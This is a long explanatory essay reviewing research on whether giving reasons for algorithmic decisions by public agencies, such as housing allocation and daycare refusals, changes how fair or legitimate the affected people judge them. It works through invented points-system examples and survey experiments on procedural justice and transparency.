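# Does explaining algorithmic public-service decisions to the people affected raise or lower their perceived legitimacy?

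## What is being explained, and what counts as perceived legitimacy?

Public agencies use computer algorithms to help decide who gets something scarce. Housing authorities rank applicants for homes, school systems pick out pupils for extra support, and police forces choose where to send patrols. The people affected usually see only a letter or a changed status on a website. Officials, lawyers and computer scientists often urge agencies to explain such decisions, arguing in part that people who know the reasons will more readily accept the result. Surveys, experiments and real cases can support or refute that claim.

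Agencies have practical reasons to care whether people see their decisions as legitimate. According to de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, a government that cannot count on acceptance must fall back on coercion, which is costly and inefficient. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, add that officials who expect the public to distrust an automated procedure may avoid it even where it would do better. Agencies also face legal pressure to explain their decisions. Under the European Union's AI Act, people can in principle request a meaningful explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision about them, but Henning and Langenbach note that the Act does not specify how agencies should provide it.

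### How a computer turns down a housing applicant

In an invented example, a town has 200 homes to let this year and 2,000 applicants. The housing authority gives 10 points for each bedroom a household lacks, up to 30; 10, 20 or 30 points for a slight, moderate or severe medical need; 3 points for each full year on the list, up to 30; and 10 points for already living in the town. One applicant lacks two bedrooms, has a moderate medical need, lives in the town and, according to the authority's records, has waited four years. She scores 20 + 20 + 12 + 10 = 62. The authority offers homes from the top of the list down, and the last home goes to someone with 70 points, so she gets a refusal.

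This is a fixed points rule, the simplest kind of allocation algorithm. Councillors chose the weights, and a clerk could do the sum by hand. With a predictive score, nobody decides how many points a missing bedroom is worth. Software finds which facts in past cases tended to go with a bad outcome, such as a long spell of homelessness, and uses them to estimate each new applicant's risk of that outcome. Moon and Guha (2026) report in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that homelessness services in North America increasingly use such scores, and public schools use similar tools to find pupils who may drop out. A matching procedure, common for school places, assigns pupils using each family's ranked choices and each school's order of priority, so a family can lose out because of what it put on its list.

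Whatever the method, scarcity makes one person's result depend on other people's. Moon and Guha give the probabilities for strict ranking. If the supply covers a whole group, each member gets a home with probability 1. If it runs out before reaching a group, each member's probability is 0. In the group where the homes run out, each member's probability is the number of homes left divided by the size of the group. Suppose 190 applicants in the town score above 70 and ten score exactly 70. The 200 homes are enough for all of them. If one more household joins at the top, nine homes remain for the ten, and each one's probability drops to 0.9. The applicant with 62 points has a probability of zero in both cases.

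An authority can soften that edge by reserving shares, say 40 percent of the homes for households with a medical need, so that every group gets some homes. In Moon and Guha's version, every member of a group has the same chance. The true reason for a refusal is then that the group's share ran out, and the authority can no longer claim that every home went to a needier household.

### Six letters

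The authority now has to write to the applicant, and "explaining the decision" could mean sending quite different letters. Each version below opens with the same statement that the authority cannot offer her a home this year.

| Kind of letter | What the authority adds |
|---|---|
| Notice | "A computer system ranked the applications." |
| Rule explanation | "We award points for overcrowding, medical need, years on the list and living in the town, and we offer homes to the highest scorers." |
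| Individual reason | "You have 62 points: 20 for two missing bedrooms, 20 for a moderate medical need, 12 for four years on the list and 10 for living in the town. The last home went to an applicant with 70." |
| Counterfactual explanation | "If our medical adviser had rated your need as severe, you would have had 72 points and we would have offered you a home." |
| Purpose explanation | "We use a points system so that homes go first to the households that need them most." |
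| Full disclosure | The complete weights and caps, the tie-breaking rule, the program code and this year's scores without names. |

A notice contains no reason, and neither does an empty explanation, although it is worded like one: "We allocate homes according to the applicable regulations." Henning and Langenbach put a sentence of this type into a letter refusing a daycare place and compared it with a bare refusal, a rule explanation, an individual reason and a counterfactual. In the counterfactual version, the mother learned that she could have received an offer if she had considered bilingual centres further from home. The letters with an individual reason or a counterfactual also included the rule explanation, so they were longer as well as more specific, and readers who preferred them may have done so for either quality.

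Counterfactuals need care in a ranked system because the cut-off can change. The authority could truthfully tell the applicant that three more years on the list would bring her to 71 points. That would have been enough this year, but in three years the cut-off may be 75. The statement is accurate about this year's decision, but offering it as advice amounts to a promise that the authority may not be able to keep.

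The choice of letter also depends on the algorithm. With a points rule, the reason for an individual decision is the sum of the points. Predictive models rely on correlations, and Henning and Langenbach point out that in some deep-learning systems, tracing which inputs led to which output is practically impossible. Counterfactuals are appealing in such cases because they only require someone to change an input and see whether the result changes.

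De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argue that agencies seeking perceived legitimacy should explain the rationale for their algorithms rather than disclose everything about the process. They distinguish openness about the process (deliberations, training data, source code) from openness about the rationale (a justification that people can follow, and the name of whoever answers for it) at each of three stages: goal-setting, coding and use. They expect full disclosure to overwhelm people with detail and increase suspicion that the real code is somewhere else. Their illustration is a sketch from the comedy show *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's details, waits, and announces, "Computer says no." Showing the claimant an inscrutable algorithm would only make the scene more absurd.

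They raise one serious objection, that justifications may be window-dressing. Officials can write a convincing one after the fact, and outsiders may need access to the process to catch them. They reply that people who must justify themselves in public tend to behave better in private too, which is plausible but hard to check. Their argument is entirely theoretical, and they concede that it rests on many assumptions and guesses. It also suits complex models better than the housing list, whose weights fit on half a page.

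### A belief, and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense of legitimacy from a normative one. The sociologist Max Weber used the word descriptively, calling an authority legitimate when the people under it believe in its right to command. In the normative sense, legitimacy depends on whether the authority really has that right, or uses its power justifiably, whatever people think. Perceived legitimacy is legitimacy in Weber's sense, a belief that an authority or a decision is rightful and that one should accept it. Legitimacy also differs from justice; the philosopher John Rawls held that institutions could be legitimate and still unjust.

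People's beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the town's computer subtracts points from applicants with foreign names and nobody finds out. The authority might have high perceived legitimacy while breaking the law. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber on roughly this ground. He argued that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people under it. The applicants would not consider the hidden deduction justified if they knew of it, so the authority fails Beetham's test but passes Weber's.

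In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) showed 572 respondents the same chart of the European Union's budget and varied only what they were told about who had made the budget: politicians, an algorithm, or politicians choosing among an algorithm's proposals. Respondents accepted the same budget less readily when told that an algorithm alone had made it.

Several other responses are closely related to this belief. Perceived fairness is a judgement about how the authority reached its decision or shared out the homes. Satisfaction is liking the result. Trust is the applicant's willingness to leave her next application to the same office or computer. Acceptance is a readiness to live with this decision, and compliance is acting on it, such as by leaving emergency accommodation on the appointed day. The same applicant may think the points rule fair, hate the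 refusal, doubt the authority's arithmetic, and still leave on time because the alternative is eviction.

### What the numbers record

Researchers mostly measure attitudes by asking people for ratings. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated an algorithm's fairness and their trust in it from 0 to 6, and its objectivity and their support for it from −3 to 3. Starke and Lünich asked about legitimacy in three parts. Input legitimacy covered whether people like the respondent could voice their opinions and influence the process. Throughput legitimacy covered whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Output legitimacy covered whether the process would reach its goals, and whether respondents accepted the decision, agreed with it and felt satisfied. These scales therefore treat fairness and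 satisfaction as parts of legitimacy. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, sort the threats that algorithms pose to government under the same three headings.

Scholars of law and policing define legitimacy differently. Tyler and Jackson (2014), in *Popular legitimacy and the exercise of legal authority*, report that the typical measure combines a felt obligation to obey with trust and confidence in the institution. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, model legitimacy as a sense of obligation that leads to compliance, and they include the trustworthiness of government among the causes of legitimacy. The two papers, both co-written by Tyler, therefore differ on whether trust is part of legitimacy or a cause of it.

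A measure of perceived fairness can itself include whether people received an explanation. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the fairness of outcomes, procedures and personal treatment, and counts receiving an adequate explanation under personal treatment. If a fairness scale includes the item "Did you receive an adequate explanation?", explaining a decision will raise the fairness score almost by construction.

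It is also unclear whether respondents keep these ideas apart. Henning and Langenbach asked, on 7-point scales, how fair the result was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The two answers correlated at 0.88, and the researchers averaged them into one index. People who read a short text and tick boxes may be reporting a single general impression, whatever word the question uses. A fairness rating is therefore useful but indirect evidence about perceived legitimacy.

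Complaints, appeals and obedience are ambiguous evidence of perceived legitimacy, though they seem firmer because they take effort or sacrifice. *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* (posted online by the Fahs-Beck Fund, 2021) reports interviews with 28 people who had lost welfare benefits for breaking work rules. Nearly all believed that the agency had punished them wrongly and knew they could appeal, yet recipients rarely use the hearings. For *Seeking Justice*, Lens interviewed 59 more New York clients about why they did or did not contest a cut. *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), the study closest to the housing list, is a book on homeless applicants in England, who usually did not challenge a refusal even though they still needed housing. A low appeal rate can mean that people accept their refusals, or that they have given up.

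A good explanation can even increase appeals. Suppose the applicant reads in her individual reason that she has waited four years, but knows that she applied seven years ago. The three missing years are worth 9 points, which would raise her score to 71 and get her a home, so she appeals. The authority's statistics show one more dispute, although the letter served its purpose by letting her spot the error. Obedience is just as hard to interpret, so researchers on policing have begun to ask separately whether people feel a moral duty to obey and whether they feel they have no choice.

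### Explained, automated, disclosed

The only direct way to test whether explaining a decision affects its perceived legitimacy is to compare explained and unexplained decisions made by the same algorithm. For example, an experiment could send some refused applicants a notice without a reason and others the reason for their individual refusal. Much of the research on government algorithms varies something else.

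One common study design compares human and machine decisions. For example, two applicants get identical letters, except that a housing officer has signed one and the other states that a computer decided. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* varied how much humans took part in decisions on policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and Starke and Lünich's budget experiment used a similar design. Researchers often find a human-automation fairness gap, meaning that people tend to rate the same decision as less fair when a machine made it. This finding matters to an agency considering automation, but it does not settle whether the agency's letters should give reasons.

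Comparing disclosed with undisclosed use of an algorithm is different again, because a computer decides in both groups but only one group is told. The result depends a lot on what people assumed beforehand, and many will have assumed that a clerk made the decision.

An agency that starts explaining an algorithm it had kept quiet about both discloses the algorithm and gives reasons for its decisions. Suppose, with invented figures on a 7-point scale, that refused applicants rate the decision at 4.0 if they assume a clerk made it, 3.3 if a notice tells them an algorithm was used, and 4.1 if the notice also gives individual reasons. The notice with reasons scores 0.8 points higher than the notice alone, but only 0.1 higher than silence. A researcher comparing the two notices could report that explanations work well, while the agency would see almost no improvement. Henning and Langenbach separated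 the effects of reasons and automation by crossing five letters with two kinds of decision-maker, making ten groups. No group faced a machine without knowing it, so their results cannot show the effect of disclosure itself.

### Whose reaction

The applicant with 62 points is an affected person because the authority decided her own case. She wanted the home, had some expectation of getting it, and can check the letter against what she knows about her own life. A survey respondent who imagines being her has no home at stake and has not waited seven years. Most of the experimental evidence comes from such respondents. Henning and Langenbach's 4,250 participants, with quotas to mirror the German population, judged letters to other people, including a Ms. L who wanted a daycare place.

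Even among respondents, ratings of the daycare refusal varied with closeness to the matter, but not in one direction. People with children rated the refusal about 0.15 points lower than people without, while those who reported more knowledge or experience of daycare allocation rated it higher.

Having a real stake in the decision may widen such differences. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, researchers asked people in the United States and Britain how willing they were to let AI decide on benefits at various trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and had claimants and non-claimants guess each other's views. Claimants were more averse than non-claimants at every trade-off. In an earlier version, *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), which covered 20 trade-offs, claimants estimated non-claimants' preferences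 without bias, but non-claimants misjudged claimants' preferences even when paid for accuracy. The studies measured willingness to use AI, so they don't show how claimants respond to being given reasons. But they cast some doubt on predictions by officials or general survey samples about what will reassure people on benefits.

Onlookers have no case of their own and tend to look at the pattern of decisions. If the town's two districts have 1,000 applicants each, and 120 of the 200 homes go to the north and 80 to the south, northerners are 1.5 times as likely to get one. If the supply shrinks to 20 homes and the highest scorers take 18 in the north and 2 in the south, the gap narrows from 4 percentage points to 1.6, but northerners are now nine times as likely to succeed. Moon and Guha prove mathematically that under strict ranking such ratios can grow without limit as resources dwindle. They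 argue that this can sharpen people's sense of inequality, but they did not survey anyone. A southerner who reads those figures in the local paper has little use for the reasons behind a stranger's result, and would more likely want to know why the authority gives 10 points for a bedroom and 3 for a year.

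## Why would reasons make people accept a decision they dislike?

An itemised list of points does not give the applicant with 62 points a home, so the claim that it makes the refusal more acceptable needs an explanation. The best-developed one is procedural justice theory, which holds that people judge an authority by how it reaches decisions and how it treats them, as well as by what they get. Researchers based the theory on the conduct of judges, police officers and bosses, decades before public agencies began to automate refusals.

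### Having a say

Bobocel and Gosse, in *Procedural Justice*, trace the idea to the early 1970s, when the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker simulated legal disputes. They varied who presented the evidence for each side (process control) and who decided the verdict (outcome control). Disputants preferred procedures that gave them process control, and thought them fairer, even when a third party such as a judge decided the verdict alone. Later researchers called process control "voice" and replicated the effect many times, including among people who got a bad result.

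Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted voice because it improved their chances of a fair result. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal made the same assumption in 1980 when he proposed six criteria for a fair allocation procedure. It should be consistent, free of self-interest and prejudice, accurate, open to correction, representative of everyone affected, and ethical. A points rule does well on consistency but less well on voice, since nobody at the housing authority has heard the applicant out.

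In 1988 the social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that self-interest could not explain all the findings. In their group-value model, people treat a procedure as a sign of their standing in the community, and their self-respect partly depends on that standing. Tyler later argued that people look for neutrality, good intentions on the part of the authority, and recognition of their status through politeness and respect for their rights. In an early study of police encounters, Tyler and Robert Folger found that citizens' satisfaction depended heavily on being taken seriously by officers, whether or not they received a citation. Police forces have since tested this idea in field trials.

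Lind and Tyler expected fair procedure to matter most for people's loyalty to an institution, and a fair outcome to matter most for their satisfaction with a single decision. Early studies of attitudes to police, political leaders and teachers supported this view.

### Reasons as a separate kind of fairness

None of Leventhal's six rules requires an authority to explain itself. That requirement came from Robert Bies and Joseph Moag, who in 1986 analysed business students' accounts of looking for jobs. The students cared about how recruiters communicated with them, and one of the four things they looked for was a justification. Bies and Moag called the fairness of this communication interactional justice. In 1993 Jerald Greenberg divided it into interpersonal justice, which concerns dignity and respect, and informational justice, which concerns explanations.

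Some researchers, including Lind and Tyler, counted treatment by officials as part of procedural fairness rather than as something separate. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the millennium*, combined 183 studies and found that the dimensions of fairness overlapped considerably, but that each helped to explain how fairly people thought they had been treated. So a courteous letter that gives no reasons may still seem less fair than one that does.

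Bies and Debra Shapiro gave business students descriptions of a manager's questionable conduct, and the half who also read an excuse for it rated the manager as fairer. They also asked students to recall a request that their own boss had refused, and those who thought the boss's explanation adequate reported less anger and resentment. The recalled cases are weaker evidence, because someone who likes the boss may remember the explanation more favorably.

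*To justify or excuse* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly affected judgements of fairness and behaviour such as cooperating, retaliating or withdrawing. Explanations helped more after unfavourable outcomes, and excuses worked better than justifications. A decision-maker who gives an excuse disclaims responsibility ("The government cut our building budget"), while one who gives a justification accepts responsibility and defends the choice ("We put medical need first").

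The finding that excuses worked better than justifications is awkward for agencies, because nearly everything the housing authority could truthfully write about its points is a justification. Blaming the computer would be an excuse, but an applicant who knew that the authority chose the computer's rules might not accept it.

### Why losers might care most

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 independent samples, including litigants, laid-off workers and students in laboratories. The review repeatedly found that fair procedure mattered a good deal to people who got bad results and much less to people who got good ones.

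Some invented ratings on a 7-point scale illustrate the pattern. Suppose successful housing applicants rate the authority at 6.0 if it gives reasons and 5.8 if it does not, while refused applicants rate it at 4.5 with reasons and 3.0 without. Reasons then raise the rating by 0.2 points among successful applicants and 1.5 among refused ones. Being refused lowers the rating by 2.8 points without reasons, but by only 1.5 with them.

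Several of the studies concerned explanations in particular. In a 1983 experiment by Folger and colleagues, 60 students did badly on a task after the experimenter changed its rules. Whether they got a good explanation for the change affected their anger and resentment more if they believed they would have done better under the old rules. At a factory that had frozen salaries for a year, communication about how and why it had done so mattered more for trust in management, plans to leave and other measures among employees in greater financial hardship.

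The study most like a housing refusal followed 106 researchers who had submitted articles to an academic journal. The quality of the editor's explanation affected how fair the decision seemed more when the journal had rejected the article than when it had invited a revision. But the researchers rated the explanation themselves, and someone who already thinks a rejection was deserved will probably also think the reasons are good. Folger's experiment avoids that problem because the experimenter decided who got an explanation. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review shows that the pattern is common, but not how large it is, because they judged the outcomes too varied to pool effect sizes. They also list a few studies that found no such pattern or the opposite one.

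Four theories could explain why reasons make people accept a decision they dislike. All four assume that people look for explanations when something bad or unexpected happens, so a family that gets a home has little reason to ask why. In Folger's theory, people feel resentment when they can easily imagine a better result and see no justification for the worse one. An applicant who is refused a home can easily imagine getting it, so the authority's best chance of avoiding resentment is to justify the refusal. A self-interested applicant might also accept losing this year if the procedure gives her confidence about next year. In the group-value theory, the refusal makes her doubt her standing in the group, and respectful treatment can remove that doubt.

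Fair procedure can also make losing feel worse. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2003), in *High Procedural Fairness Heightens the Effect of Outcome Favorability on Self-Evaluations*, found that results affected people's opinions of themselves more when the procedure was fair, because a fair procedure led them to attribute the result to themselves. A pupil who misses out on a school place in a lottery can blame luck. If the school turns the pupil down after a careful, well-explained assessment, the pupil may respect the school more but feel worse.

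### The objection from Sweden

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) accept much of the theory but conclude that governments can gain little acceptance for their policies by improving procedures. Early in their project they surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the actual procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. Many of the others related people's perceptions of fairness to their other attitudes. If people call a procedure fair because they like the result, such studies will make fairness seem influential even if changing the procedure would have no effect.

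The team therefore ran 27 experiments in Sweden that varied the procedure and also recorded whether participants got the result they wanted. In most of the 18 vignette experiments, participants gave their opinion on banning religious symbols in local schools, then read that politicians, expert administrators or voters in a referendum had decided the matter. In the nine field experiments, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. After a discussion, each class decided by a randomly assigned procedure. In one version, the experimenters sided with the losing option and made the class vote again.

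In one vignette experiment with 312 adults, having voters rather than experts decide raised perceived fairness much more than it raised acceptance. On scales from 0 to 1, participants rated the procedure 0.285 higher on fairness if voters had decided, and each additional point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.378 points more acceptance. The effect on acceptance through fairness was therefore 0.108 (0.285 × 0.378), and a slight negative direct effect reduced the total to 0.097. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.397, of which 0.323 was direct and 0.074 came from making the procedure look fairer.

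Across the 27 experiments, the median total effect on acceptance is 0.34 for the result and 0.04 for the procedure. This gap is much larger than Esaiasson and colleagues suggest when they describe the effect of the result as consistently about twice that of the procedure. The result had a statistically significant effect in every experiment, and the procedure did so in seven. In a further test, with a panel of 1,001 Swedish adults and a live controversy over banning begging, the effect was 0.42 for the result and a non-significant 0.02 for the procedure.

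These experiments are weaker evidence about refusal letters than about referendums, because none of them varied the reasons people received and they concerned policies that apply to everyone. Esaiasson and colleagues cite a suggestion by Kwok Leung, Kwok-Kit Tong and Lind that procedure matters less for such policies than for decisions about individuals, such as those by planning authorities or the police. A housing refusal is a decision about an individual, although the points rule behind it is a policy. But Esaiasson and colleagues add that many laboratory experiments on individual decisions also found much larger effects for the outcome than for the procedure, and that the researchers treated this as a mere check that the experiment had worked.

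They also found no sign that procedure mattered more to people who lost. This conflicts with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, perhaps because the two looked at different kinds of decisions. A person can accept being turned down by an employer or a journal for good reasons, but someone who opposes a ban on religious symbols has no particular reason to like it better because experts chose it.

Procedural justice researchers mainly reply that acceptance of a single decision is the wrong test. Lind and Tyler had already predicted that outcomes would dominate reactions to single decisions, and Tyler later emphasised how fair procedures gradually affect an authority's legitimacy. Esaiasson and colleagues concede that fair arrangements may build trust over the long term, which experiments that question people soon after a decision could not detect. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the practical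 case for giving reasons, because an authority that does so might gain legitimacy over the years and still find this year's refused applicants as unhappy as ever.

### When openness costs trust

Political scientists have also tested whether governments gain support by being open about their decisions. Jenny de Fine Licht did much of this work, and later co-wrote the theoretical argument that agencies should explain an algorithm's rationale rather than disclose everything. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) describes two experiments with very different results.

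In one study, upper secondary students read about a school conference that set rules on mobile phones and on complaints against teachers. They judged the procedure least fair when the conference met in private and gave no reasons. When the representatives explained their decisions afterwards, students thought the procedure as fair as one they could watch by webcam. They rated the webcam meeting above the private one with explanations only if they also read an extract in which the representatives debated respectfully and changed their minds, rather than one of hard bargaining. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) conclude that decision-makers can gain a good deal of legitimacy by carefully justifying decisions made behind closed doors.

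In the other experiment, members of the public read a newspaper article about a health authority that stopped funding fertility treatment to pay for more psychiatric care for adolescents. Most versions also specified whether doctors or politicians had made the decision and whether they had consulted a citizens' panel. People who read only about the decision trusted the health care institutions most, even more than those who read a favourable account of public participation. De Fine Licht and Naurin suggest that people know health services have to ration but would rather not see officials weigh one kind of patient against another. Psychologists call such choices taboo trade-offs because spelling them out offends people even when somebody has to make them.

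de Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, tested this idea with 1,032 participants, comparing ordinary spending decisions on culture and leisure with decisions on traffic safety, which affect people's lives. Openness could raise acceptance, but the effect depended on the policy area. Giving justifications alone could bring benefits without the possible costs of fuller openness. Housing probably lies between the two areas. Telling a family that its moderate medical need earned 20 points, when a severe one would have earned 30, comes uncomfortably close to putting a price on illness.

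In a further experiment with 1,099 participants, de Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* found that people who believed a decision process was open thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But that belief depended mainly on cues, such as outsiders' statements that the process was open, and actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance. An authority with a reputation for openness might therefore gain more acceptance than one that really is open, which is a reason for caution in using perceived legitimacy to judge an agency's conduct.

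*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues) reports more encouraging results from 1,546 Dutch adults. Each participant read about the regulator for financial markets, education or health care. A control group got only a general description. The others read that the regulator had given an offending organisation a second chance and later imposed a sanction. Some also read how the regulator decided to impose the sanction, some read why, and some read both.

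Overall, participants who read about the decisions trusted the regulator more than the control group did. The increase was significant for education and health care but not for finance, and the effect was small, explaining about 2 percent of the variation in trust. Adding reasons to the news of the decisions did not increase trust further overall, although it did help the education regulator. Participants also agreed more with the sanctions than with the second chances, so part of the gain may have come from learning that the regulators punish offenders. The participants were onlookers, whereas an experiment on how refused applicants react would need to include people directly affected by the decision, like the school that had to pay the fine.

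Two studies that took account of whether people liked the decision cast doubt on whether reasons make people accept one they dislike. Seyd, Cichocka and Panayiotou (2022), in *Decision responsiveness and the legitimacy of public agencies*, had 401 British adults read about a council's decision on a controversial mobile phone mast. They varied whether the council had consulted residents, followed their preferences or acted in their broader interests. Acting in residents' interests made the decision seem more legitimate, even when it went against their stated preferences, but this gain disappeared among participants who disliked the decision. Esaiasson and colleagues combined a survey experiment with a real case and found that politicians won more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. However, people on the losing side found it hard to believe that the politicians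 had listened.

These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that losers care most about procedure, and I doubt a housing authority would win over most refused applicants by telling them its system serves the neediest. This purpose explanation resembles the council's appeal to the common good. The older evidence in favour of explanations is about the reasons given for a particular person's bad result, which are closer to an individual reason.

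### Reassurance, respect and suspicion

An explanation can reassure people by reducing uncertainty. People who know nothing about an office may suspect it of carelessness or corruption, and de Fine Licht and Naurin note that being able to check on officials can ease such suspicions. They add that a skeptical reader could dismiss reasons written after the event as mere talk and put more trust in information from a third party. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues similarly propose that details of an actual decision make an agency feel closer and replace stereotypes about wasteful government. They suspect that this is harder in a technical field such as finance, which could explain the weaker result there. If so, it may also be harder when a complex algorithm makes the decision.

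People can feel respected because an authority made the effort to explain its decision, even if its reasons don't convince them. But they may become frustrated if they learn more about the decision and can do nothing about it. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite evidence that people react worse to having no voice when reminded of it, and that having a voice with little influence can anger them more than having none. An authority that sends the applicant a full breakdown of her points without offering a way to correct them risks the same reaction.

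Reasons also give people something to examine, and people look hardest for flaws in conclusions they dislike, which psychologists call motivated scepticism. An applicant who is refused a home will look for errors in the list of points, which a successful applicant would probably skim. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues expected this scepticism to favour giving reasons, since a clear rationale could satisfy a sceptical reader where a description of the procedure would not. Their results supported this only for the education regulator, whose decision participants had rated the most difficult of the three. The same scepticism can make a weak reason worse than none, because the reader can attack it.

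## Do people rate automated public decisions as fairer when reasons are given?

In survey experiments, people usually rate automated public decisions as fairer when reasons are given, though the gain depends on the decision and on what the decision letter contains. Older research left open whether people want reasons from a computer as much as from a person. Henning and Langenbach tested this most directly, by varying the reasons and the decision-maker independently.

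### Refusing Ms. L a daycare place

Each participant read about three people in random order. M, an asylum seeker from Afghanistan whom the authorities have assigned to a reception centre in Cologne, asks to move to Hamburg, where his sister lives. Ms. L, who mainly works from home, applies to three nearby bilingual daycare centres for her three-year-old daughter. Ms. A, who has a bachelor's degree in business psychology, applies for a master's programme in psychology in Düsseldorf. The authority rejects all three requests.

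Each participant saw the same kind of letter every time, so someone who read a bare refusal to M also read bare refusals to Ms. L and Ms. A. Half of the participants got letters that ended "Yours sincerely, Meyer" and gave no indication of whether Meyer had used a computer. The others got letters with a remark that the decision was fully automatic, "without human involvement", and a closing line that a machine-generated letter is valid without a signature. Few agencies would announce automation so bluntly, and milder wording might have produced a smaller gap between the ratings of human and automated decisions.

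The table paraphrases the five daycare letters. The gain is the rise in perceived fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7, over the bare refusal, averaged over human and automated decisions. The last column shows how many points higher participants rated the human decision than the automated one.

| Letter | What the authority adds to the refusal | Gain | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Nothing | – | 0.63 |
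| Empty explanation | It follows the regulations that apply to daycare places. | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Rule explanation | It goes by the room available in the centres a parent has chosen, so that children get care close to home when they need it. | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Individual reason | The rule, plus the fact that the centres she named have no free place at present. | 1.46 | 0.26 |
| Counterfactual explanation | The rule, plus the remark that she could have had an offer if she had considered bilingual centres further from home. | 1.06 | 0.36 |

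Ms. L learns from the individual reason that the centres are full, but not why other children got the places, which a disappointed parent would probably want to know. Even so, the letter with this reason raised ratings by about a point and a half, more than any other letter did in any of the three cases.

The counterfactual scored significantly lower than the individual reason, whether Meyer or the machine had decided. The wording may explain this, since the authority first promises care close to home and then says Ms. L should have looked further away, but Henning and Langenbach did not test this. In the refugee case, the counterfactual scored slightly higher than the individual reason, although the difference could be due to chance.

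### From unfair to nearly neutral

Across all three cases combined, the pattern is similar but flatter.

| Letter | Gain, human decision | Gain, automated decision | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty explanation | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Rule explanation | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Individual reason | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |

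Participants rated the fairness of refusals given without reasons at about 3.2 when a person named Meyer had signed them and 2.7 when a machine had decided. The gap was 0.58 after adjusting for age, gender, education and parenthood. An individual reason raised the rating by 0.82 for the human decision and 1.22 for the automated one, which narrowed the gap to 0.19. An empty explanation raised the human decision's rating slightly more than the automated one's, so the gap widened, but by too little to rule out chance.

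Henning and Langenbach checked whether the human letters gained less only because their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and found that the ratings were not bunched there. They did not establish why the automated letters gained more. Perhaps a signature already suggests that somebody has looked at the file, while an automated letter does so only if it mentions a fact from the case.

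On these figures, if an agency whose clerks now send refusals without reasons switched to automated letters with individual reasons, ratings would rise by about 0.64 points (1.22 − 0.58), despite the penalty for using a machine. If it kept the clerks and had them write the same reasons, ratings would rise by 0.82. Most of the improvement comes from the reasons, which the agency could give without automating.

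Even with an individual reason, participants went only from thinking the decisions unfair to being roughly neutral about them. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, they gave these decisions an average of 4.0 when a human made them and 3.9 when they were automated. (The appendix seems to have swapped the automated decision's ratings for individual reasons and for counterfactuals, because 3.9 fits the other results only if it belongs to the individual reason.) The type of letter, the decision-maker and the participants' own backgrounds together accounted for only 7 to 12 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the case.

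An individual reason from a machine raised the rating of the decision itself by 1.16 points and the rating of how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant by 1.26, even though the applicant had still lost. These results support giving reasons more strongly than the Swedish experiments do. But Henning and Langenbach asked about fairness, not about whether Ms. L should accept the refusal. In Sweden, acceptance rose much less than perceived fairness did, and I would expect the same here.

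### Where the gap stayed open

Henning and Langenbach conclude that individual reasons effectively closed the gap in the refugee and university cases but not in the daycare case. The university result is clear, with remaining gaps of 0.06 for the individual reason and 0.08 for the counterfactual. In the refugee case, the gap is better described as narrowed than closed. The remaining gaps of 0.18 and 0.22 count as closed because they were not statistically significant, while the daycare gap of 0.26 counts as open because it was. A rough calculation from the reported probability puts the true refugee gap for the counterfactual letter anywhere between slightly below zero and half a point.

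People do not always rate automated decisions as less fair than human ones. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions, for example in traffic control. Where there is a gap, having a human review the algorithm's recommendation can also narrow it. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that this worked in court cases even when the scrutiny was minimal.

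In the university case, the rule explanation raised ratings by only 0.17, while the empty explanation, which contained no information, raised them by 0.51. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the rule was too long. Another possibility is that participants thought the university had made a mistake. The rule letter gave the admission limit as a final grade of 2.10, and participants had read that Ms. A's grade was 1.90. Lower grades are better in Germany, so she had met the only numerical requirement in the letter. The rule also required a relevant degree, but a reader who compared the two grades could reasonably have overlooked that.

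The individual reason cleared this up by adding that she had 8 credit points in physiological and biological psychology, fewer than the university required. The gain then rose to 0.96. If this reading is right, a rule explanation can do little good, or even harm, when readers can apply the rule themselves and reach a different decision. The housing applicant whose records show four years on the list instead of seven would be in the same position.

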